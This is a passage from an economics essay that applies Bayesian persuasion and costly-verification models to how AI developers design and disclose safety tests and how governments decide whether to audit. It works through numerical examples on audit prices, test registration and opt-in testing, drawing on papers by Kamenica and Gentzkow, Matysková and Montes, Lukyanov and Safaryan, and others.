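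A graph of the developer's payoff against the government's belief also shows the 60%. The payoff is 0 below a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there on. Bayes' rule requires only that the beliefs a test produces average 0.3, and every set of beliefs with that average can come from some test. The developer can therefore reach any point at a belief of 0.3 on a straight line between two points of the graph. The line from a belief of 0 to a belief of 0.5 has a height of 0.6 at 0.3, and no other line is higher there. If the payoff rose in proportion to the belief, the graph would be a straight line and the choice of test would not matter. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender can't gain more by any other form of communication, so 60% is the most persuasion can achieve here.

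### The option to audit

Suppose the government can buy a perfect audit after seeing the developer's result. A correct decision is worth 1 to the government, a wrong one 0, and the audit costs k. If a model that passed has probability μ of being safe, approving it without an audit is worth μ on average, and auditing it first is worth 1 − k. The government therefore audits when μ is less than 1 − k.

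If an audit costs 0.2, the government would audit all 60 models that passed the old test and approve only the 30 safe ones. To avoid the audit, the developer has to design a test where a model that passes has an 80% chance of being safe. Such a test passes the 30 safe models and 7.5 unsafe ones, so the developer wins approval 37.5% of the time. That is less than the 60% it would get from the old test without an audit, but more than the 30% it would get with one.

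| Price of a perfect audit | Chance that a model is safe after a pass | Models approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit possible | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 33.3% | 96.7% |

The government carries out no audits in any of these cases. If the developer ran no test, an audit costing 0.2 would raise the government's payoff from 0.7 to 0.8. If the developer designs its test to avoid the audit, the payoff rises to 0.925 and the government spends nothing. Counting the audits carried out, or the dangers they found, would therefore make the power to audit look useless even though it raises the government's payoff.

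The threat of an audit is also credible without any promise from the government, because the developer's test leaves some doubt after every pass. If the test were any more lenient, the government would want to audit. The audit must be affordable, though. In this example, an audit that costs 0.5 or more has no effect on the test.

### Why the developer does the government's checking

*Bayesian persuasion with costly information acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2023) extends this argument to any finite number of states and decisions. The receiver can also choose how thoroughly to investigate and what to look for. An investigation costs more if it removes more uncertainty on average. Uncertainty is often measured by entropy, which is highest when all states are equally likely and zero when the state is certain.

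They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which the government never audits. Suppose some result of the developer's test would lead the government to run an audit. The developer could build that audit into its own test, which they assume costs it nothing. The government would then reach the same beliefs and decisions as before. It would not want to investigate further, because it had already chosen the most thorough audit worth paying for. The developer does as well as before, and the government saves the price of the audit.

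The developer's problem is thus the one that Kamenica and Gentzkow solved, with one added constraint: after every test result, the government must prefer deciding immediately to auditing. As audits get cheaper, fewer of the government's possible beliefs meet this constraint. The developer then has fewer tests to choose from, which can hurt it but cannot help it.

An earlier version by Matysková (2018) describes a seller who lets a customer hear a song before buying the record, knowing that the customer can look for more information online. The stakes are the same as in the approval example. If an audit costs 1.5 times the entropy it removes, the seller's method gives a belief of 66% after a pass and approval 45% of the time. If it costs 0.5 times the entropy, these figures become 88% and 34%. At that lower price, fully settling an even-odds question would cost about 0.35. If the government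 could only buy a perfect audit at a fixed price of 0.35, the developer would have to raise the belief to only 65%. The government therefore puts much more pressure on the developer when it can buy a small audit to settle a small doubt than when it must choose between a full investigation and none.

The result depends on several assumptions. One is that the developer's own testing is free, which Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) do not assume in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*. Another is that an audit does not become easier as the government learns more. In their 2021 working paper, Matysková and Montes give an example in which investigation does become easier as the receiver (here, the government) learns more, perhaps because the receiver already knows where to look. The sender (the developer) then leaves part of the investigation to the receiver. A detailed safety report could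 make an audit easier in this way by showing auditors where a model's weaknesses are.

When there are two possible states and two possible decisions, cheaper audits can only help the government, as long as the developer has something to gain from persuasion. A developer that wants approval regardless of the true state discloses just enough information to prevent an audit, and it has to disclose more as audits get cheaper.

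### When the government can also restrict or ban

When the government has more than two options, cheaper audits can leave it worse off. Matysková and Montes show this for a sender and a receiver who agree on the direction of a decision but not on its size. Suppose a model is equally likely to be more or less dangerous than the current rules assume. The government can tighten or ease its conditions by one or two steps, or leave them alone. If it knew which was true, it would want to move two steps, while the developer would want it to move one. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the government's choice and the choice that side wants.

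If the government cannot audit, the developer designs a test that leaves it 87.5% sure whatever the result, the highest certainty at which it still moves only one step. If audits are cheap enough, a government that is 87.5% sure would investigate further and might then move two steps, so the developer tells it less. When an audit costs 15 times the entropy it removes, the test leaves the government only 84% sure, and the government's expected loss rises from 2 to 2.25. At 6 times, the loss is about 2.67. Just below that cost, the developer can no longer keep the government to one step, so it reveals everything and the government's loss drops to zero. If the government instead preferred smaller moves than the developer does, the developer would reveal everything regardless of what audits cost.

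Governments have intermediate options for AI models, such as the limited release that American officials requested for GPT-5.6. Suppose 20 of 100 models are unsafe and the government's losses are as follows.

| | Approve | Restrict | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Unsafe model | 100 | 40 | 0 |

The developer gains 10 from the approval of a safe model and 7 from a restricted release of any model. It gains nothing from a ban. It also gains nothing from the approval of an unsafe model, because accidents would cancel its profits. It therefore agrees with the government that an unsafe model should not be fully released, but it wants to avoid a ban.

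The developer's best test clears some of the safe models and flags the rest along with all the unsafe ones. Without audits, it flags 16 safe models and 20 unsafe ones. A flagged model then has a 56% chance of being unsafe, the highest chance at which the government restricts a model rather than bans it. If a perfect audit costs 25, the government restricts flagged models without an audit only when that chance is 50% or less, so the developer's test flags four more safe models.

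| Price of a perfect audit | Unsafe models flagged | Safe models flagged | Government's average loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit possible | 20 | 16 | 9.6 |
| 25 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 22 | 20 | 30 | 11 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 12 |
| Below 19 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

As the price of an audit falls from 25 to 20, the test becomes less informative in Blackwell's sense, and the government still carries out no audits that might make up for the lost information. At prices below 19, the developer would have to flag so many safe models that it does better by revealing everything.

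The loss comes from a fairly responsible developer. A developer that also profited from the approval of unsafe models would tell the government nothing useful without audits, for an average loss of 16, and an audit priced at 20 would reduce that loss to 13.3. To get candour from the responsible developer, the government could commit to never banning a model. The developer would then flag only the unsafe models, and the government's loss would be 8 whatever the price of an audit. That is lower than every loss in the table except the one with very cheap audits, but the government would have to allow the release, under restrictions, of models that everyone knows are unsafe.

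### When a worse audit is better

A government may not be able to tailor its audits as Matysková and Montes assume. A small testing centre may have one standard set of tests, which takes the same time and is equally accurate whatever the developer has shown. Bizzotto, Vigier and Rudiger (2020), in *Testing, Disclosure and Approval*, study a certifier that relies on both applicants' disclosures and its own tests. If the certifier can't commit to how much it will test, applicants may disclose less. The certifier may then prefer to be limited to a test that is more expensive or less accurate.

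In their model, the certifier can buy only one test, with a fixed accuracy and a fixed fee. Matysková and Montes analyze a similar case, and their formulas apply to the approval example, in which 30% of models are safe. Suppose the audit is right 80% of the time and costs 0.05. The developer could prevent the audit by designing a test in which models that pass have a 75% chance of being safe, and it would then win approval 40% of the time. It can win approval slightly more often with a much vaguer test, which gives 10 models in 100 a 75% chance of being safe and the other 90 a 25% chance.

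The government approves the 10 and finds it barely worthwhile to audit the 90. The audit passes 35% of those 90, including a fifth of the unsafe ones. A model that passes has a 57% chance of being safe, so the government approves it. The developer now wins approval 41.5% of the time, up 1.5 percentage points, partly because of the auditors' mistakes. But the government's payoff, after paying for the audits, falls from 0.90 to 0.75.

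| Audit | Audits per 100 models | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, price 0.05 | 90 | 0.75 |
| 80% accurate, price 0.10 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 75% accurate, price 0.05 | 0 | 0.87 |

If the audit is more expensive or less accurate, the government is less willing to use it on a doubtful model. The developer then has to win approval through its own test, so it goes back to one that keeps the government from auditing. A perfect audit would also avoid the problem, because it makes no mistakes for the developer to exploit. The problem arises when the audit is cheap enough for the government to use freely but makes enough mistakes that the developer benefits from facing it.

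Bizzotto and colleagues suggest in a 2019 version of their paper that certifiers can benefit from committing to simple testing rules. One such rule would be to reject, without an audit, any model that is more likely to be unsafe than safe after the developer's own test. With the 80% audit at 0.05, this would raise the government's payoff from 0.75 to 0.90. The rule would be hard to keep, because the government would gain from auditing some of the models it had promised to reject. In a related result from *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024), a regulator that wants the market to be as well informed as possible prefers a less precise test than it could have.

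### Do developers commit to a test in advance?

All these results depend on the developer fixing its test before it sees the outcome. Kamenica and Gentzkow give medical research as an especially clear case of fixing a test in advance. Researchers must publicly register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider it, and drug companies submit their trial designs to the American regulator beforehand. Departing from the registered design invalidates the study.

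AI developers' commitments are looser, since a safety framework that names a dangerous capability may not specify which test to use. A developer that gets a bad result can then change the test or the version of the model and try again.

Suppose the developer announces the test that passes three-sevenths of unsafe models, but can secretly run it twice and report the better result. If the errors in the two runs are independent, 67% of unsafe models will pass at least once. A model with a reported pass then has only a 39% chance of being safe, and a government that suspects a second run will reject it. To get back to 60% approval, the developer would have to announce a stricter test, which an unsafe model passes 24% of the time on each run. If the developer could run the test as often as it liked, only a test that unsafe models never pass would persuade the government.

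The developer does not have to commit to publishing the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcome is the same if the developer sees the result privately and can withhold it but not fake it, provided the government knows which test was run. The government treats silence as a failure. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Messages* (Nguyen and Tan, 2019), the sender designs the test in public, sees the result in private and can misreport it at a cost. Nguyen and Tan find conditions under which the sender reveals everything.

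Even a developer that already knows the truth can do some persuasion of this kind. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) studies a sender who learns the facts first and can then make only true, checkable statements, which may be vague. When the receiver has a limited number of decisions to choose from, the sender might not reveal everything. For example, suppose 30 safe models and 30 of the unsafe ones share a checkable feature, such as a score above a certain level on a standard benchmark. If their developers report only that feature, the government approves all 60, just as it would after the developer's best test. The developers of the safe models have no reason to say more, since they get approval anyway.

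If the government cannot see how a developer designed its test, it can't reward a strict one. Every developer would then use a test that its model was sure to pass, and the government would learn nothing from a pass. If a perfect audit reduced the government's payoff by 0.2, the government would have to audit every model, leaving it with a payoff of 0.8, and the developer would win approval 30% of the time. Both would gain from a public register that committed developers to their evaluations before the first run, which would raise the government's payoff to 0.925 and the developer's chance of approval to 37.5%.

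Not every developer would welcome a register of tests. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2020) studies an agent who gathers evidence for a decision maker with a higher standard for approval than the agent's own. The agent benefits from testing in secret only if the decision maker is already sufficiently inclined to approve. A developer that officials distrust therefore has its own reasons to commit publicly to its tests in advance, while a trusted one may prefer to keep its tests hidden and choose which results to disclose.

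## When cheaper checking leaves the government less informed

A developer that can test its model and publish the results for free might as well do the government's checking itself, as in Matysková and Montes's equilibrium. If testing and publishing are costly, the developer may prefer to leave some of the checking to the government, and cheaper audits make that more attractive. Lukyanov and Safaryan, in the October 2026 version of their paper, work out when this happens and who is worse off as a result.

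In their model, a developer wants as many governments as possible to approve its AI model. The developer designs a test and commits to publishing the result. Each government sees the result and decides whether to pay for an audit, which always reveals whether the AI model is safe. Only that government knows what its audit would cost. In the simplest case, every government approves an AI model that is at least 50% likely to be safe, and loses 1 if it approves an unsafe one or rejects a safe one. The same calculations apply to a single government whose audit costs the developer does not know.

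The parameter κ sets the developer's cost of publishing. Approval by every government is worth 1 to the developer, and the developer's test costs κ times the variance of the beliefs that its results produce. An uninformative test is therefore free, and a test costs more the more sharply it separates safe models from unsafe ones. The parameter r measures how easy auditing is. Governments' audit costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1/r, so the highest audit cost is 1.25 when r is 0.8 and 0.5 when r is 2, the largest value the model allows.

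### Audits that overturn approval and audits that rescue it

Suppose r is 1, and a good test result leaves governments 70% sure that a model is safe. Without an audit, they would approve it with a 30% chance of being wrong, so an audit is worth 0.3 to them. The 30% of governments whose audit costs less than that will buy one. On average, 30% of those audits will show that the model is unsafe, so the developer loses 9% of its approvals.

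A bad result that leaves governments only 30% sure has the opposite effect. They would reject the model, but 30% of them audit it first, and three in ten of those audits show that it is safe. The developer gets approval from 9% of governments that it would otherwise have lost. In general, if μ is the chance that the model is safe, the share of governments that approve it is

1 − r(1 − μ)² when μ is at least 50%, and rμ² when it is lower.

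Cheaper audits therefore reduce what a good result is worth to the developer and make a bad one less damaging.

The cost of publishing determines which effect governs the developer's choice of test. If κ is below 2, the developer's best test has a bad result that proves the model unsafe and a good result that leaves governments at least 50% sure the model is safe. With κ at 0.5, the good result leaves them exactly 50% sure until r reaches 1.5. If audits become easier than that, the developer makes the good result more convincing, to discourage audits and have fewer approvals overturned. At r = 2, a good result leaves governments 63% sure. Cheaper audits thus increase disclosure here, and they always hurt the developer. Some governments audit even when publishing is free, because a full investigation is the only audit available to them and one public test has to serve governments with very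 different audit costs.

If κ is above 2, governments are always exactly 50% sure the model is safe after a good result, and the developer adjusts the bad result. As audits get cheaper, the developer may make the bad result vaguer. A model with a bad result then has some chance of being safe, so some governments audit it, and the vaguer test also costs less. Once audits are cheap enough, the developer publishes nothing.

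The developer can gain from this. The figures below, calculated from Lukyanov and Safaryan's formulas, assume that 30% of models are safe and publishing is very expensive (κ = 16).

| Ease of auditing (r) | Chance of being safe after a bad or good result | Approval rate | Cost of publishing | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits possible | 25% or 50% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 28% or 50% | 11.5% | 0.064 | 0.051 |
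| 0.8 | 30% (nothing published) | 7.2% | 0 | 0.072 |

The developer wins fewer approvals, but it saves more by publishing less than it loses from the missed approvals. Governments pay to identify some of the safe models themselves, yet their average loss, counting both mistakes and audit costs, falls from 0.30 to 0.26. Cheaper audits can therefore benefit both sides even when disclosure falls.

### More audits and less knowledge

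A government does worse when its extra audits don't make up for what the developer stops publishing. Suppose a government judges 100 AI models, 10 of them safe, with a new audit cost for each model, and that κ is 3 and r is 0.8.

The developers' best test gives a good result to all 10 safe models and to 10 of the 90 unsafe ones, and shows that the other 80 are unsafe. The government audits 8 of the 20 models with good results and finds that 4 are safe and 4 are not. It approves the 4 safe models and also the 12 it didn't audit, 6 of which are unsafe. Each developer therefore has a 16% chance of approval, which leaves it with 0.04 on average after it pays 0.12 for its test.

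Now let r rise to 2, so that no audit costs more than 0.5. If developers kept the same test, the government would audit all 20 models with good results and approve only the 10 safe ones. A 10% chance of approval would be worth less than the 0.12 that the test costs. No other test would leave developers better off than publishing nothing, so they stop publishing. The government then faces 100 models that each have a 10% chance of being safe. It audits whenever that costs less than 0.1, which happens 20 times, and finds 2 safe models. It rejects the rest, including the other 8 safe ones.

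The number of audits rises from 8 to 20, but the number of models the government knows for certain are safe falls from 4 to 2, and the number it knows for certain are unsafe falls from 84 to 18. It makes 8 mistakes instead of 6. It spends less on audits, 0.01 per model instead of 0.02, because it buys only the cheapest ones, but its total loss still rises from 0.08 to 0.09. Each developer's payoff falls from 0.04 to 0.02.

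The government also makes a different kind of mistake. It used to approve 6 unsafe models, and now it rejects 8 safe ones. Even an official who mainly fears dangerous releases could have done better with the earlier information, by rejecting the 12 doubtful models and still approving 4 safe ones instead of 2. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that the government's final information gets worse in Blackwell's sense, so the earlier information is at least as useful for any decision.

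If the developers had kept publishing, the government would still have carried out 20 audits, but it would have known the truth about all 100 models. The government can therefore carry out the same number of audits and have either complete knowledge or very little. The American testing centre's total of more than 40 evaluations does not show how well informed officials are unless we also know what developers published and what they would have published without the testing.

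The change is not steady as audits get cheaper. These figures are for the same 100 models.

| Ease of auditing (r) | Models audited | Models known to be safe | Government's loss per model | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits possible | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 5 | 0.075 | 0.030 |
| 1.4 | 14 | 3.2 | 0.084 | 0.016 |
| 2.0 | 20 | 2 | 0.090 | 0.020 |

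Up to r = 1, developers do not change their test, and the government gains from cheaper audits. Above r = 1, developers make the bad result vaguer, and at about r = 1.5 they stop publishing. The government is still better off at r = 2 than if it could not audit at all.

### How special the example is

Lukyanov and Safaryan prove this result only for a small range of cases. If 10% of models are safe, κ has to lie between 2 and 3.6. If κ is 3, r has to start between 0.4 and 1 and end at 2 or very close to it. The range shrinks as safe models become more common and vanishes as their share approaches half.

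The example also assumes a high publishing cost: 0.12 when approval is worth 1, or $120 million for a model whose approval is worth $1 billion. Staff time and legal review are unlikely to cost that much, though losing an important trade secret might. The example proves that cheaper audits can leave everyone worse off, but it gives little reason to expect this from an ordinary safety evaluation.

This result also requires governments to have almost the same standard for approval. If their standards are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, audits prevent exactly as many approvals as they add. Cheaper audits then have no effect on the developer, which publishes nothing if publishing has any cost.

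Lukyanov and Safaryan also study standards that cluster around 50% but still differ widely. In the most concentrated case they consider, cheaper audits increase disclosure when κ is below 0.22, reduce it between 0.22 and 2.28, and increase it again above that, as long as publishing is worthwhile at all. For example, if 10% of models are safe and κ is 2.8, the developer publishes nothing while audits are expensive but starts to publish once r passes about 0.6. Even at r = 2, a good result from the developer raises the estimated chance that a model is safe to only about 14%. That persuades a few lenient governments and makes others more willing to audit, and the approvals from those audits make the test worth its cost. The cost of publishing alone is therefore not enough to predict the effect of cheaper audits.

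### When governments share what they find

Governments can pool their results, as the British and American institutes did when they tested models together. Lukyanov and Safaryan represent this as a chance that any audit result automatically reaches all the other governments before they decide. Governments choose at the same time whether to audit, so none can wait to see what the others find. Each has less reason to audit if another may supply the result.

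Suppose two governments think a model is 40% likely to be safe, both approve at 50%, and r is 2. Without sharing, each audits if its cost is below 0.4, so each has an 80% chance of auditing and learning whether the model is safe. If they always share, each audits only if its cost is below 0.22, which has a 44% chance. The chance that at least one of them audits is then 69%, so each government's chance of learning whether the model is safe falls from 80% to 69%.

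Both governments are still better off. The average loss from mistakes rises from 0.08 to 0.12, but spending on audits falls from 0.16 to 0.05, so each government's total loss drops from 0.24 to 0.17. When audits are rarer to begin with, sharing leaves governments better informed. If each government had a 40% chance of auditing without sharing, full sharing would raise its chance of learning the truth to 49%.

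This example holds the developer's disclosure fixed. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that full sharing can reduce information when the developer is free to respond, but in their two-government example this happens only when each government's chance of auditing alone is between 61.8% and 62.5%, and the chance of learning the truth then falls by less than half a percentage point. The gain in welfare is much more general, since for any given public result, more sharing makes governments better off on average, whatever their standards.

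Sharing audit results can affect disclosure differently from making audits cheaper. When audits are fairly expensive and results are seldom shared, at some publishing costs the developer publishes less if audits become cheaper but more if sharing increases. Both changes raise the developer's payoff. A lower price encourages a government to run its own audits, while the prospect of getting someone else's result discourages it.

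As a group of governments with a fixed chance of sharing audit results grows, the developer eventually publishes nothing. Each government almost never audits, but the expected number of audits across the group grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of its size. Every government's chance of learning the truth approaches 100%, and its expected loss approaches zero. Governments can therefore be almost fully informed even when the developer discloses nothing, provided that an audit by any one of them can inform them all. Classified results that stay in one country would not have this effect.

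### Why other models favour cheaper audits

Cheaper audits look better in models where the developer can publish for free. In *Information Design with Costly State Verification*, Yang (2024) studies a sender that reports on a project whose quality ranges from 0 to 1. The receiver wants average quality above some standard and can pay for an audit after seeing the report.

If audits always succeed, the developer does best by recommending every model above a safety cutoff that is just high enough for the government to approve without auditing. Suppose all safety levels from 0 to 1 are equally common and the government's standard is 0.6. If an audit costs 0.1 or more, the developer recommends models above 0.2, whose average safety is exactly 0.6. The cutoff rises to 0.34 if an audit costs 0.05, and to 0.50 if it costs 0.01. The share of models approved falls from 80% to 50%, and the government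 is better off even though it never audits.

Yang's sender never leaves the receiver with a doubtful project that would be rejected unless an audit showed it was good, because the sender can reveal at no cost which of those projects are good and be certain they are approved. Lukyanov and Safaryan's developer would have to pay to reveal the same information, so it may leave governments to discover it. Cheaper audits can therefore benefit their developer, but can only hurt Yang's sender.

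In Yang's model, audits do take place if they sometimes fail. If an audit costs 0.01 and succeeds 90% of the time, the cutoff is 0.34 instead of 0.50. The developer tells the government to approve models between 0.50 and 0.92 immediately. It groups the safest models with those between 0.34 and 0.50, and the government audits that group, approving any model on which the audit fails. The safest models make the unsafe ones in the group look safer, and the developer gains whenever an audit of an unsafe model fails. If an audit with the same success rate took place regardless of what the developer published, the developer's best test would not change, so here disclosure increases only because the government can choose whether to audit. According to Lukyanov and Safaryan, the 2026 version of Yang's paper finds that cheaper or more reliable audits never make a correct decision less likely when all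 quality levels are equally common.

The effect of audits depends on when the government commits to them as well as on what they cost. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Costly State Verification* (Pramanik, Roy and Venkatesh, 2026), the government sees the design of the developer's test and then, before the result comes in, sets its chance of auditing. Publishing is again free. A successful audit reveals the truth, and a higher chance of success costs more. The government audits more when relying on the test alone would lead it to make more mistakes on average, so the developer can reduce auditing only by making its test more informative. The developer never discloses less than it would without audits.

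In the earlier approval example, 30 of 100 models are safe, and the developer's best test without audits also passes 30 unsafe ones. Under one schedule of audit costs that fits the assumptions of Pramanik and colleagues, the government would respond to that test with an audit that has a 78% chance of success, and only 6.7 of the 30 unsafe models would get through on average. With a stricter test that passes only 20 unsafe models, the chance of a successful audit falls to 63% and 7.4 get through, so the developer would choose the stricter test. If auditing cost twice as much, the developer would keep its original test. Being able to audit cannot leave the government worse off, because the developer never tells it less as a result and it can choose not to audit.

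In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, the developer attracts extra audits by making bad results vaguer. It cannot do this if the government has fixed its chance of auditing in advance, because audits are then as likely after a good result as after a bad one. A testing centre that planned its work from developers' published test plans would be close to the case Pramanik and colleagues describe. One that waited for the safety report before deciding whether to audit would be closer to Lukyanov and Safaryan's case, and would face the problem in their model if publishing were expensive enough.

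In all these models, the developer runs the test it announced. Zhou's *Essays in Strategic Communication and Information Design* drops that assumption and lets the receiver check which plan the sender followed. Making checks easier improves communication considerably if the sender's commitment is weak, but has little effect if it is strong. AI developers seldom bind themselves to a particular test, so governments might learn a good deal by checking whether a published result came from the test the developer promised to run.

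## Opt-in audits and which developers agree to them

When a government needs a developer's permission to audit, it learns something from the developer's answer before testing starts. Agreeing suggests that the developer expects a good result, and refusing suggests the opposite. How much the answer reveals depends on how accurate the test is, how burdensome it is for the developer and who will see the result.

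### Why a better test attracts fewer developers

Kartik and colleagues apply their theorem about beliefs to this choice. In their setup, a developer has private, possibly incomplete information about how safe its model is. It can take a test at a fixed cost. The government sees whether the developer took the test and, if so, the result. The developer's payoff is the government's final estimate of the model's safety, minus the cost of any test.

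Developers with safer models expect better results, so they gain more from testing. In every equilibrium, therefore, only developers whose models are above some safety cutoff agree to the test. Kartik and colleagues prove that this cutoff rises as the test becomes more informative in Blackwell's sense. If there are several equilibria, the result holds for the ones with the most and the fewest participants.

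The following figures are a constructed illustration, not taken from the paper. Suppose developers know exactly how safe their models are, all safety levels from 0 to 1 are equally common, and submitting to the test costs 0.1. The test reveals a model's safety with probability a and otherwise reveals nothing. If developers above t agree, the government estimates (1 + t)/2 for those whose test reveals nothing and t/2 for those that refuse. A developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way:

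at + (1 − a)(1 + t)/2 − 0.1 = t/2, so t = (a − 0.8) ÷ a.

No developer refuses the audit when a is 0.8 or less. The share that refuses is 11% when a is 0.9 and 20% when a is 1, meaning the test always works.

A more accurate test can lead the least safe developer to refuse. If it refuses, the government estimates its safety at 0. Suppose it agrees, and the probability that the test reveals its safety, a, is 0.8. There is then a one-in-five chance that the test reveals nothing and the government assumes the developer is as safe as the average participant, at 0.5. That chance is worth 0.1, exactly what the test costs. When a is 0.9, the chance is worth only 0.05, so the developer refuses. A marginal participant benefits from being grouped with safer developers, and a more accurate test reduces that benefit. The safest developer gains from a more accurate test, but it would have agreed anyway.

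| Chance that the test reveals the model's safety | Refuse if submitting costs 0.1 | Government's mean squared error | Refuse if submitting costs 0.4 | Government's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0.050 | 50% | 0.017 |
| 80% | 0% | 0.017 | 75% | 0.035 |
| 90% | 11% | 0.006 | 78% | 0.039 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.0007 | 80% | 0.043 |

When submitting costs 0.1, the government gains from a better test even though some developers refuse it. The government also learns more from whether a developer agrees. With a test that works 80% of the time, every developer agrees, so the government's estimate stays at 0.5. With a perfect test, the estimate rises to 0.6 when a developer agrees, before the result arrives, and falls to 0.1 when a developer refuses.

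When the cost of submitting is 0.4, the government's error is more than twice as large with a perfect test as with one that works 40% of the time, because so many developers refuse the perfect test. That cost is very high, given that the safest and least safe models are 1 apart on the same scale. It might apply to a developer that had to hand over its most valuable trade secrets or delay a launch by months.

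As with costly publishing, developers gain on average from a more accurate test, because fewer of them bear the cost of taking it.

### Rigour and participation

A testing body that measures safety precisely can attract more developers by reporting its results in less detail. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, study a certifier that wants to inform the public as well as possible but can only grade products whose sellers apply. They prove that reporting exact grades is never the best policy. The best policy is either a simple pass mark or an "honors" scheme, which reports the top results exactly and gives everyone else who passes the same grade.

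Their example also has quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows the best version of each scheme when the test always works.

| What the certifier reports | Don't apply at a cost of 0.1 | Mean squared error | Don't apply at a cost of 0.4 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grade | 20% | 0.0007 | 80% | 0.043 |
| Pass only | 50% | 0.021 | 50% | 0.021 |
| Pass, with exact grades at the top | 10% | 0.0002 | 40% | 0.011 |

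At a cost of 0.4, the honors scheme passes everyone above 0.4 and reports exact grades only above 0.8. A developer at 0.5 would not apply for an exact grade. Under the honors scheme, it gets the same grade as every developer between 0.4 and 0.8, so the public estimates its safety at 0.6, which is just high enough to make applying worthwhile. The public doesn't learn exact grades for the developers in this range but can now tell them from those below 0.4.

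Exact grading can also attract no applicants at all. Suppose safer models are more common, so that average safety is two-thirds, and applying lowers a developer's payoff by 0.35. If nobody applied, even a developer with a perfectly safe model would get only 0.65 by applying, less than the 0.67 it gets by not applying. A pass mark could still attract applicants in this case.

Product labels fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries. Only five of these gave exact grades or more than a few levels, whereas all five mandatory labels did. But the mandatory group is tiny, and voluntary labels may be simple for other reasons, such as being easier to read.

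Coarse reporting is harder for a government that tests models itself, because the officials who decide how to treat a release could not know the exact result, even if a model had barely passed a test for biological weapons. A testing centre could more plausibly give officials the full results and publish only that the model passed.

A profit-seeking certifier has a reason to tell outsiders even less. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) finds that a monopoly certifier may earn the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. In the constructed example above, a certifier could sell every developer a certificate that conveyed no information, for any fee below 0.5. Every developer would pay because the government would assume the worst of one without a certificate. Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead to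 full disclosure.

This extreme result depends on the setting. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), the seller chooses its quality, and the certifier does improve buyers' information and encourage better products. But Kartik and colleagues show more generally that, at any given fee, a monopoly tester sells more tests if they are less informative, even when sellers are unsure of their own quality. Private AI auditors paid by developers could therefore be tempted to weaken their tests, as could a government centre that politicians judged by how many developers had signed up.

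A more precise test can also reduce participation because the certifier charges a higher fee for it. In the model of Asseyer and Weksler, sellers start out not knowing their quality, and buyers cannot see who took a test. Under these conditions, a profit-seeking certifier prefers to offer a precise test at a high fee, which only some sellers buy. The paper cites American municipal bonds, where credit ratings have around 20 grades and only about half of the bonds are rated. The much coarser Energy Star label covers 96% of the American dishwasher market.

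### Who asks for the test

Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, compare tests that sellers request with tests that buyers request. A seller requests a test to show that its product is good, so buyers can learn from the lack of a test. When buyers decide whether to test, they learn nothing new about the seller from the fact that a product is untested.

Suppose there are 100 sellers, half with a good product worth 10 to a buyer and half with a poor one worth 2. A good product costs 7 to make, a poor one costs nothing to make, and a test costs 1. If sellers can buy tests at that price, the 50 with good products do, and buyers then know that the untested products are poor, so 50 tests reveal the quality of all 100 products.

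If only buyers can order tests, Stahl and Strausz's formulas imply that the good sellers and about nine of the poor ones charge the same high price. Buyers test 77% of these products, or about 45, and catch about seven of the nine poor sellers. The other two sell their products as good ones. The five tests saved are worth less than the lost sales of poor products, which buyers would have bought at a lower price.

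The ranking reverses if somebody subsidises buyers' tests heavily enough. If the tests are free, buyers can test 80% of high-priced products, which deters every seller of a poor product from charging the high price. That takes only 40 tests, compared with 50 when sellers request them. In this example, tests that buyers request are better for society whenever buyers pay less than 0.61 per test, although each test still costs 1 to carry out.

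An opt-in audit resembles a test that the seller requests. The point about lost sales doesn't apply very well to AI, because keeping an unsafe model off the market may be a benefit. But as with a seller's test, outsiders can infer something from the absence of an audit only if the developer could have had the model tested. This inference is weaker if the testing centre is too small to test every model that developers offer, because outsiders cannot tell whether a developer refused testing or is still waiting for it.

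Stahl and Strausz do not consider the risk that sellers who pay for tests will corrupt the testers. Publicly funded audits reduce that risk. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms that stop companies from choosing private auditors who will favour them.

### When the public sees only who took part

CAISI's testing agreements are public, but most of the results are not, so the public has to interpret a developer's participation without knowing how its model performed.

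In the example where submitting costs 0.1, suppose a share w of the developer's payoff depends on the government's estimate of the model's safety, and the rest depends on the public's. The government sees the test result, while the public sees only whether the developer agreed to the test. If the test works with probability a, the developer behaves as if it worked with probability w times a. When the test always works and w is one half, developers behave as if it worked half the time, so they all agree. The government then learns exactly how safe each model is, but the public learns nothing because every developer makes the same choice.

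Publishing the results would make 20% of developers refuse. The government's error would rise from zero to 0.0007, and the public's would fall from 0.083 to the same level. The government would therefore lose very little accuracy by informing the public, unless publication also revealed trade secrets or hazardous details, which would give developers more reason to refuse.

When results are secret, the public learns something from a developer's participation only if w times a exceeds 0.8. A developer that cares a lot about its public reputation will take part whatever its model is like, so customers learn little from its participation.

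The public might learn more from what happens after the test. If officials were sure to stop any dangerous model, a launch would show that the model had passed. But NIST's announcement of the CAISI agreements mentions no power to block a release. A launch therefore shows only that officials either found nothing that made them use other powers or had not finished testing.

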